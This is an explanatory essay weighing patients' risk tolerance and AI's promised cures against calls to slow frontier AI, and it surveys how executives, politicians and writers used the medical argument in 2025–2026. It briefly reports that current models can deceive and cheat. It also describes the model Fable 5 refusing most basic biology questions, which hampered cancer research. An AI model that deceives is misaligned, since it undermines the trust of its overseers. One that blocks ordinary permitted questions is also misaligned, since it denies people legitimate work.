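Peay, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating acceptable risk of death from gene therapy*, used it in 2023 with 263 people who had Duchenne muscular dystrophy or cared for someone who did. The imaginary therapy would not cure the disease, and its benefit would be temporary. On average, respondents would accept a 2.4% risk of death to treat a newborn, and 5.4% for a patient in the last year of being able to lift his hands to his mouth. Depending on the stage of the disease, 22% to 33% of respondents would accept a risk of death above 10%.

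PPMD's *Newly Published Study Evaluates Patients' and Caregivers' Acceptable Risk from Gene Therapy* (2025) reports that the Duchenne charity sent the American results to the FDA in May 2023 for its advisers' meeting on Elevidys. The advisers narrowly backed the therapy, but nobody can tell how much the survey influenced them.

Some parents are more afraid of the risks than averages suggest. In interviews for *Gene therapy as a potential therapeutic option for Duchenne muscular dystrophy*, 7 of 17 parents found even a 1% risk of death highly worrying or unacceptable. Some had already had the bad luck of having a child with a rare disease. "I feel like we're always that one percent chance one," said one, who would probably still have taken the risk.

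The second method, a discrete-choice experiment, can weigh several features of a treatment at once. Sutphin, LeBlanc and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care*, used it with 176 patients who had multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. CAR-T is a treatment in which doctors alter a patient's own immune cells to attack the cancer. It can give a long period without further treatment, but it is dangerous in the first few months. Each patient answered eight questions about pairs of imaginary treatments, and one pair might have looked like this:

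| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the cancer returns | 3 years | 5 years |
| Limits on daily activities | Minor | Minor |
| Risk of a long hospital stay from severe side effects | 0% | 0% |
| Risk of death from treatment within three months | 0% | 5% |

The researchers varied the features from question to question. They then used a statistical model to assign points to each level of each feature so that the points best predicted which treatment people chose. The maximum acceptable risk is the risk of death that loses as many points as the extra years gain.

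For two more years without a relapse, that risk was 8%, or an average of about one percentage point for every three months without cancer. The questions offered only risks of 0, 1, 5 and 10%, so the 8% is an estimate between the last two.

It also describes only the 65% of patients who were willing to trade. Another 28% would accept no increase in the risk of death, whatever the benefit, and the remaining 7% answered more or less at random. Sutphin and colleagues invited 1,139 patients, and only 17% opened the survey. Two-thirds of participants had a four-year degree. Participants had lived with myeloma for more than five years on average, so their answers may not represent those of newly diagnosed patients.

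The patients who would trade would instead accept a 30% risk of the hospital stay, but only if the treatment carried no risk of death. They would refuse a drug that combined the two maximums from the results, an 8% risk of death and a 30% risk of the hospital stay. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022), in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, warn against combining maximums in this way and calculate which combinations of risks people would accept.

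### Patients and everyone else

In Bostrom's model, the sicker people are, the more risk they should accept. The Duchenne results are consistent with this, since the acceptable risk roughly doubled as the disease advanced. Patients also seem willing to accept more risk than their doctors. According to *Reassessing the approach to informed consent*, adults with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, would accept a 30% risk of death from a stem-cell transplant, while physicians put the acceptable level at 20%.

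Doctors are a poor substitute for the general public, and healthy people's answers about illness vary widely. In *When is it considered reasonable to start a risky and uncomfortable treatment*, about 1,000 respondents imagined being critically ill and said what chance of survival would justify a harsh treatment. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100%. About 29% would accept a chance of a third or less, and 34% wanted at least two-thirds. With so wide a range, patients as a group could differ from healthy people by a fair amount and the two groups' answers could still overlap almost completely.

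Some very sick people are much more cautious than the model implies. *Risk willingness in multiple system atrophy and Parkinson's disease* describes a study of 49 people with multiple system atrophy, a fatal brain disorder that usually progresses faster than Parkinson's, and 38 people with Parkinson's. The researchers offered them an imaginary treatment that would cure them or kill them suddenly. The median patient with multiple system atrophy would accept a 1% risk of death, and the median Parkinson's patient would accept a 0.055% risk.

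Suppose a patient with multiple system atrophy expects to live another 8 years, or 25 if cured. By Bostrom's simplest rule, which counts only years of life, the patient should take the treatment at any risk of death, x, for which

(1 − x) × 25 > 8,

which means any risk below 68%. The median patient stopped at 1%. A quarter of the group would accept 25% or more, and a quarter would accept almost nothing, so the disease alone says little about what a given patient wants. The researchers had expected people with such a poor quality of life to take more risks, and many would not.

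Patients' choices about ALS treatments are also less desperate than the campaigns for ALS drugs might suggest. *Real-World Treatment Preferences Among People Living with ALS* reports interim results from 52 respondents, nearly all of whom had the disease. Survival had an importance score of 19.8 and side effects 18.5. The sample is very small, but these people had only a few years to live and still cared about side effects almost as much as about survival.

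These numbers are only rough guides, because few people have a feel for the difference between a risk of 0.05% and one of 1%, and people who answer a survey question about sudden death may choose differently in a hospital. The acceptable risks range from 0.055% to 30%, and some of that variation must come from how the researchers asked. Still, the results give little support to the idea that serious illness makes most people willing to risk their lives for a small chance of success.

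### A risk that falls on everyone

In all of these studies, the person who risks death is also the person who might get better. None measures how much risk to everyone a patient would accept for a cure that reaches the sick first, which is the choice involved in slowing frontier AI.

The Duchenne parents come closest, because they accepted a risk on someone else's behalf. Peay and colleagues found no significant difference between carers and adults who had the disease. But the child who faced the danger also stood to benefit. A father who accepts a 5% chance that a therapy will kill his son might well refuse if it carried the same risk for the boy's healthy sister, and an AI disaster would endanger both children.

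For that reason, patients would probably accept less risk from AI than from a drug. But they might accept more, because an AI catastrophe may seem remote and speculative to someone who is losing the use of their hands, and people more readily accept a danger they don't fully believe in.

Researchers could adapt the myeloma experiment to test whether illness makes people more willing to accept risk from AI. Each option would state how soon a treatment would arrive, how likely it was to work for the respondent, and how likely AI was to kill everyone in the meantime. Patients, carers and healthy people would all answer the same questions. Researchers could then estimate the highest risk of AI killing everyone that each group would accept to get a cure one year sooner. If the groups gave similar answers, illness alone would not turn many people against a slowdown.

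## How the medical argument is used in AI politics now

People in the AI industry promise cures mostly to make AI popular, and less often to argue against a particular slowdown. When the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, the opponents reporters quoted talked about China, market competition and who would control the industry.

### Andreessen's charge of murder

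Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and invests heavily in AI, makes one of the bluntest medical arguments against slowing AI. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the deaths that AI would have prevented, had it been built, "a form of murder".

Medicine takes up very little of the manifesto. Andreessen argues mostly that growth is good, that technology is its only lasting source, and that free markets are the best way to get it. Of his three examples of deaths that AI could prevent (car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire), only pandemics involve disease. Car crashes are arguably his best example, because a safer self-driving car doesn't need ten years of clinical trials. But self-driving software does only one job, and most proposals to slow frontier AI wouldn't restrict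 it.

In a June 2023 essay, Andreessen called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error. He doesn't believe in such a catastrophe, so he doesn't weigh its risk against the deaths from a delay. The essay mentions curing all diseases in passing, next to interstellar travel, and ends with a warning that China might come to dominate AI.

A critic at Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously trying to slow AI in science and medicine, and also asked about the lives that AI might end. The first question was fair at the time, since the pause letter of that March covered only models more powerful than GPT-4. The objection is weaker now that general models have begun to propose uses for drugs and mechanisms for editing genes. Andreessen's manifesto offers no good answer to the second question, except to readers who already share his view that the danger is imaginary.

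Six months earlier, three think-tank researchers had made a more careful version of the argument in R Street's *Stop the AI Pause*, a reply to the pause letter. They described what they had learned at the Cleveland Clinic about AI that detects strokes, heart attacks and cancers early, and wrote that a pause "might mean delaying and foregoing these advances". They were right to say "might", because software that finds a stroke on a scan is narrow medical AI, which the letter did not ask anyone to stop building. Their other arguments, that existing laws could handle most problems and that a one-sided halt would help China, do not depend on medicine.

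### Who was listening

Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was listening to Andreessen and would have him as a star guest at his AI forum the following week. In May 2024, Schumer and three other senators published a plan that set a goal of at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence and did not propose a pause. But a pause had never had much support in the Senate, so the plan is weak evidence that Andreessen's charge of murder persuaded anyone.

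In July 2024 Andreessen endorsed Donald Trump for president. He and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, said the main reason was the Biden administration's policies on start-ups, cryptocurrency, AI and taxes.

Other executives took the medical case to Trump directly. On January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration, Altman and Larry Ellison, a co-founder of the software company Oracle, joined him at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers. Ellison said AI could help design a cancer vaccine for an individual patient in about 48 hours. Trump offered to use emergency powers to help the companies get electricity, though he talked mainly about jobs and competition with China. The executives wanted help to go faster, which is easier to ask of a president than rejecting a safety measure.

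Trump has also acted on AI's medical promise. In September 2025 he ordered federal agencies to use AI in childhood cancer research, and his administration doubled the funding of a $50 million data programme. This kind of policy is popular and cheap. It could probably continue under almost any slowdown, since researchers don't need the next frontier model to collect and analyse patients' records.

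### Replies to the September 2026 call

Amodei put the cures in the opening paragraph of his call for a slowdown. The people who rejected or criticised it gave other reasons:

| Person | Position | Main reason quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Against a slowdown | The United States has to stay ahead of China |
| David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser | Companies may slow down on their own, without an antitrust waiver or an approval system | Leading companies want to form a cartel and control their regulator |
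| Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta | Against a coordinated slowdown | Customers won't use AI that disobeys them |
| Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | Against a slowdown or new laws | Companies can be both fast and safe |
| Satya Nadella, head of Microsoft | For "deliberate pacing" | A handful of companies must not control it |

When reporters asked Trump about the proposal to slow AI, he answered that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he soon described efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" and said that he was himself a sufficient guardrail.

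According to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026), Sacks wanted to hold AI companies accountable through ordinary product liability rather than government approval. He suspected that Amodei's request for permission to coordinate was an attempt to keep rivals out. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a Patriot Post column by the conservative writer Erick Erickson, develops the point by arguing that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit, while a start-up can't. Erickson adds that Anthropic's model Claude wrote nearly all of the column, so its evidence needs checking, but the economics are sound.

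Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its AI agent, Muse, because of safety and security concerns, and hadn't asked anyone else to do the same. Huang also thought a company should stop if its product wasn't safe, but otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

These positions are hard to reconcile with Andreessen's. He objected to "any deceleration", but Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, and Zuckerberg was proud of having done so. A voluntary delay would hold up a cure as long as a compulsory one. If Sacks and Zuckerberg thought that slowing AI was killing patients, they would hardly have encouraged companies to do it on their own. They objected to coordination and to the government's role in it.

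The opponents of a slowdown may have left out the sick because they didn't need that argument. Anyone who argues that the lives saved by AI outweigh the danger admits there is a danger. Trump thinks the fears are a hoax and Huang calls the choice between speed and safety a false one, so neither has a reason to admit this. The argument that people will die because of delay is more useful to people like Bostrom, who take the risk seriously and still want to move fairly quickly. If another accident convinced more politicians that AI is dangerous, opponents of a slowdown would have to argue that the danger was worth it, and they would probably mention cancer much more often.

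Amodei's stated hopes also make the medical argument awkward to use against him. At a conference on September 15, he said that even if AI stopped advancing, companies were using only 5% or 10% of its possible value. On that estimate, existing models could provide 10 to 20 times the value companies now get from them. He was talking about companies in general rather than medicine, where progress often depends on finishing a trial. But if the figure is even roughly right for hospitals and laboratories, they could still get much more out of existing models during a slowdown.

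### What the paid campaigns promise

The AI industry pays for political persuasion largely through two linked groups. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a fund that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its backers include Andreessen, Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Its nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, runs advertisements about issues and does not have to name its donors.

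Both groups have presented their message as economic. Before Build American AI began its campaign in late 2025, Leading the Future's two heads promised to highlight what AI offers "workers and communities", according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. They wanted federal rules to replace state rules. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* reported that in May 2026 the groups were still promoting AI's economic benefits to voters and planned to spend $140 million on the midterm elections.

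In September, Build American AI turned to data centers with a multimillion-dollar campaign in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas. Wilkins (2026), in *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads*, quotes its warning that driving investment away would take away "good-paying jobs", weaken communities and damage America's ability to lead. The warning doesn't mention medicine. Individual advertisements may do so, but if medical benefits were central to the campaign, the group would probably have told reporters.

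Promising jobs makes sense when the audience lives near a building site. It is more surprising in the national campaign, because curing disease is the public's most common hope for AI. In 2004, supporters of California's stem-cell measure spent more than $30 million on a campaign about cures, and they won. The AI groups planned to spend more than four times as much (not adjusted for inflation) on a message about jobs, which most people find less appealing.

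Their consultants may have learned that voters distrust grand promises about health, as Engagious found in its dial tests. They may also think that using AI changes people's minds more than promises do. According to Axios, Leading the Future believes that people who use AI every day become less afraid of it. If that is true, offering people a free app would help the industry more than making promises about Alzheimer's.

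Some of the money is spent to influence who wins elections rather than to change anyone's mind about AI. In early 2026 Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. One advertisement criticised him over work that his former employer, the software company Palantir, did for the immigration police. In Georgia, the group spent $1.1 million to help two Republican House candidates win primaries in safe seats. A member of Congress who owes a seat partly to this money may vote against a slowdown regardless of what voters think about cures.

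Anthropic makes the largest medical promises of any AI company, but in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group opposes the AI industry's main political fund.

### Bereavement, money and public office

Amodei's reasons for wanting cures are personal. His father died in 2006 after a long illness, which was part of why Amodei switched from physics to biology. In a 2025 interview, he said that a new treatment raised the cure rate for the disease from 50% to roughly 95% within about four years of his father's death. He said that he got angry when people called him a doomer, because he knew what AI could do for people like his father.

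Amodei's father would probably have lived if medical research had gone a few years faster, which makes his death a strong example of the harm delay can do. Amodei concludes that AI is worth building, but he still wants to build it more slowly.

He reconciles the two by considering what researchers would do with the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could have learned little from the weak models of the time about controlling strong ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them, and he thinks the benefits of a delay now outweigh the harms. Bostrom's two-stage model has similar implications for timing. Someone who accepted this reasoning could have opposed the pause in 2023 and supported the slowdown in 2026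 while caring just as much about the sick.

Other AI leaders have put money into medicine or longer life, and they disagree about pace:

- In 2023 *MIT Technology Review* reported that Altman had invested $180 million in Retro Biosciences, a start-up that aims to add ten healthy years to human life. He supports a slower pace and says it "will be well worth this cost", as Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports.
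- In 2016 Zuckerberg and his wife, the paediatrician Priscilla Chan, pledged $3 billion towards curing, preventing or managing all diseases by the end of the century. He opposes a coordinated slowdown, but argued from market forces even though few people are better placed to argue from medicine.
- Andreessen's firm runs a $500 million biotech fund with Eli Lilly, whose chief executive doubts that AI will cure cancer in a decade. Andreessen opposes slowing down at all.
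- The investor Peter Thiel has given money to research on ageing since 2006. In lectures in 2025, he warned that fear of catastrophes, including one caused by AI, could lead people to accept a tyrannical world government.

In a group this small and mixed, we can infer very little about someone's position on a slowdown from their wish to cure disease or live longer. Commercial position is a somewhat better guide. Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead and might keep their lead if everyone slowed down together. Meta is trying to catch up, and Nvidia sells chips that would be less urgent to buy during a slowdown. But Musk agreed with Amodei too, even though he entered the race years after OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

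Private hopes for a longer life could still influence people who don't mention them in public. A 75-year-old donor who expects AI to slow ageing has a reason to resist delay, but it would be embarrassing to give, and the need to beat China sounds better to a Senate committee. So the executives' public statements can't prove that longevity has no influence on them. The statements are better evidence that they don't expect longevity to persuade other people.

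The longevity movement has also had a member high in government. Jim O'Neill, who once ran the SENS Research Foundation, a charity that funds research on ageing, became deputy secretary of the US health department in June 2025. In 2014 he proposed that the FDA let people use new drugs at their own risk once companies had shown the drugs were safe, with proof of effectiveness to come later. This is close to the right-to-try position, and an official who holds it could do a good deal to speed up trials and approvals. But the health department doesn't decide how fast companies may train AI models, and a supporter of faster drug approval could still think frontier AI needs stricter rules.

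### A patient who wants AI to slow down

In June 2026 The Atlantic published *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, an essay by Emma Pierson, a professor who works on AI and medicine. At 20 Pierson learned that she carried a mutation that greatly raises the risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. Her mother, who has the same mutation, developed breast cancer at 45. Pierson is 35 and had her ovaries removed a few weeks before she wrote the essay. She writes that carriers of her mutation have a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by age 40.

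She also knows Amodei, whom she met at Stanford 15 years ago when he worked in a laboratory that developed early tests for cancer. He became her mentor and warned her away from screening companies that exaggerated what they could do. She now finds herself hoping that new frontier models will disappoint.

Her first reason is that she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon. Like the drug makers who rejected Amodei's timeline, she points to slow trials and limited data, which more intelligence alone would not fix. Most AI experts in a survey she advised on also expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do.

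She also thinks that scientists have hardly begun to use the AI they have. AlphaFold has not yet transformed drug development, and programs that match or beat radiologists at reading many kinds of image are not in full use. Her doctoral students, who used to write code to analyse medical data, now describe what they want in plain English, and one had just made a discovery with AI's help.

Pierson's main reason is that powerful AI will do much more than cure cancer. If cures were its only effect, she writes, she would cheer for it. She describes Anthropic's release of its model Fable 5. The company feared someone might use the model to make biological weapons, so it blocked answers to most basic biology questions, which made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than weaker, older models. A couple of days later, the US government forbade foreign nationals to use the model, and Anthropic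 shut it down entirely. Pierson concludes that institutions aren't ready for models that arrive this fast.

A supporter of faster AI could also use this story to argue that caution by a company and a government kept cancer researchers from using a model that already existed. The story fits both readings, and it suggests that a badly prepared release can leave patients with neither speed nor safety.

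The essay's title makes Pierson's choice sound like a greater sacrifice than her argument implies. If AI is unlikely to cure cancer in time for her, she gives up little by asking for a delay. She is also much further from death than the patients with the most reason to hurry, and doctors can cure most breast cancers found early. Suppose her annual risk of death is 0.5%, which is probably too high. By Bostrom's simplest rule, if AI's risk falls by 10% a year, even a 5% chance that AI kills everyone would be reason enough for her to prefer waiting a year.

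Her essay is still important evidence that someone can have a frightening diagnosis in the family, know the science, and favor delay. A campaign that claimed to speak for cancer patients would have to account for patients like her. Amodei is a stronger challenge to the medical argument against delay, because he believes the cures would come fast and still wants to slow down.

### What cures would not fix

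Ruxandra Teslo, a writer with a background in biology, doubts that cures would reconcile people to AI even if they came. In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, Teslo (2026) observes that opposition to data centers alarmed technology leaders, who decided they had a public-relations problem. She thinks people as far apart as Amodei and Sacks have settled on curing cancer as the best argument for AI.

She thinks they have misunderstood what people fear. Residents who object to a data center talk about water, electricity and noise, but she suspects these complaints are a respectable way to express a vaguer fear that machines will make people unnecessary. She compares this with nuclear power, which people came to associate with bombs and poisoned landscapes regardless of its actual risks.

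Losing a job is the most concrete form of the fear of becoming useless. Work gives people status, company and some control over their lives as well as an income. Teslo cites a poll in which Americans strongly preferred a response to AI that created good jobs over one that paid people directly. The promise of better health will not do much to reassure someone who has this fear.

She thinks leaders bring up cancer because nearly everyone still agrees that disease is bad, while people no longer share a language for talking about dignity and purpose. She considers curing disease a noble aim, but she doesn't think a vague promise of it is worth permanently diminishing most people's lives.

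Part of this is guesswork. People who complain about electricity bills may be worried only about the bills, and it would be hard to design a poll that showed otherwise. Her narrower claim, that the promise of cures doesn't address worries about work and control, fits the surveys well, because the same people often hope for cures and want stricter rules.

Teslo does not try to settle whether society must choose between cures and jobs. Her argument applies better to what kind of AI to build than to when to build it. A two-year delay would postpone both the cures and the job losses, and people would still eventually face any job losses that were permanent. The delay would help with Teslo's problem only if governments used the time to protect what people value about work.

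### The reply on behalf of patients

Someone who thinks this debate ignores the sick could answer both writers that illness already takes away what Teslo wants to protect. A woman with ALS loses her job, then the use of her hands, and then her voice. To her, a cure is the way to regain her independence and purpose, and it would be odd to tell her that other people's sense of usefulness comes first. Teslo's objection is about what happens to most people, and a majority can be too quick to decide that its own unease matters more than a minority's lives.

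Pierson can accept a delay for herself but not for anyone else. She had the option of an operation that reduced her risk, though with terrible consequences for her. People with pancreatic cancer or Huntington's disease mostly have nothing comparable. Her advice to make better use of existing tools is sensible, but scientists could follow it while companies kept building better ones, so it isn't a reason to slow down.

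The people who would lose most from slowing AI are also the least likely to be heard, because someone who dies just before a delayed cure arrives can't complain about the delay. The same is true of patients who die while a regulator holds up a drug. Workers who lose their jobs to AI, by contrast, know what happened and can vote about it.

This reply is right that patients' losses count and that other people tend to forget them. It doesn't show that the losses are large enough to justify the present pace. The future victims of an AI disaster can't complain in advance either, and some of them would be patients. The argument is much more convincing against a ban with no end date than against the delay of a year or two that Amodei has in mind, because such a ban might keep a cure from everyone who now has ALS for the rest of their lives.

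The medical argument also supports giving patients a say in how fast AI develops. AIDS activists won seats on the committees that planned federal HIV trials and changed how researchers ran them. A regulator that set the pace of frontier AI could also reserve seats for patients. Not all of them would vote for speed, since Pierson would be as well qualified for a seat as someone who wanted the next model as soon as possible.
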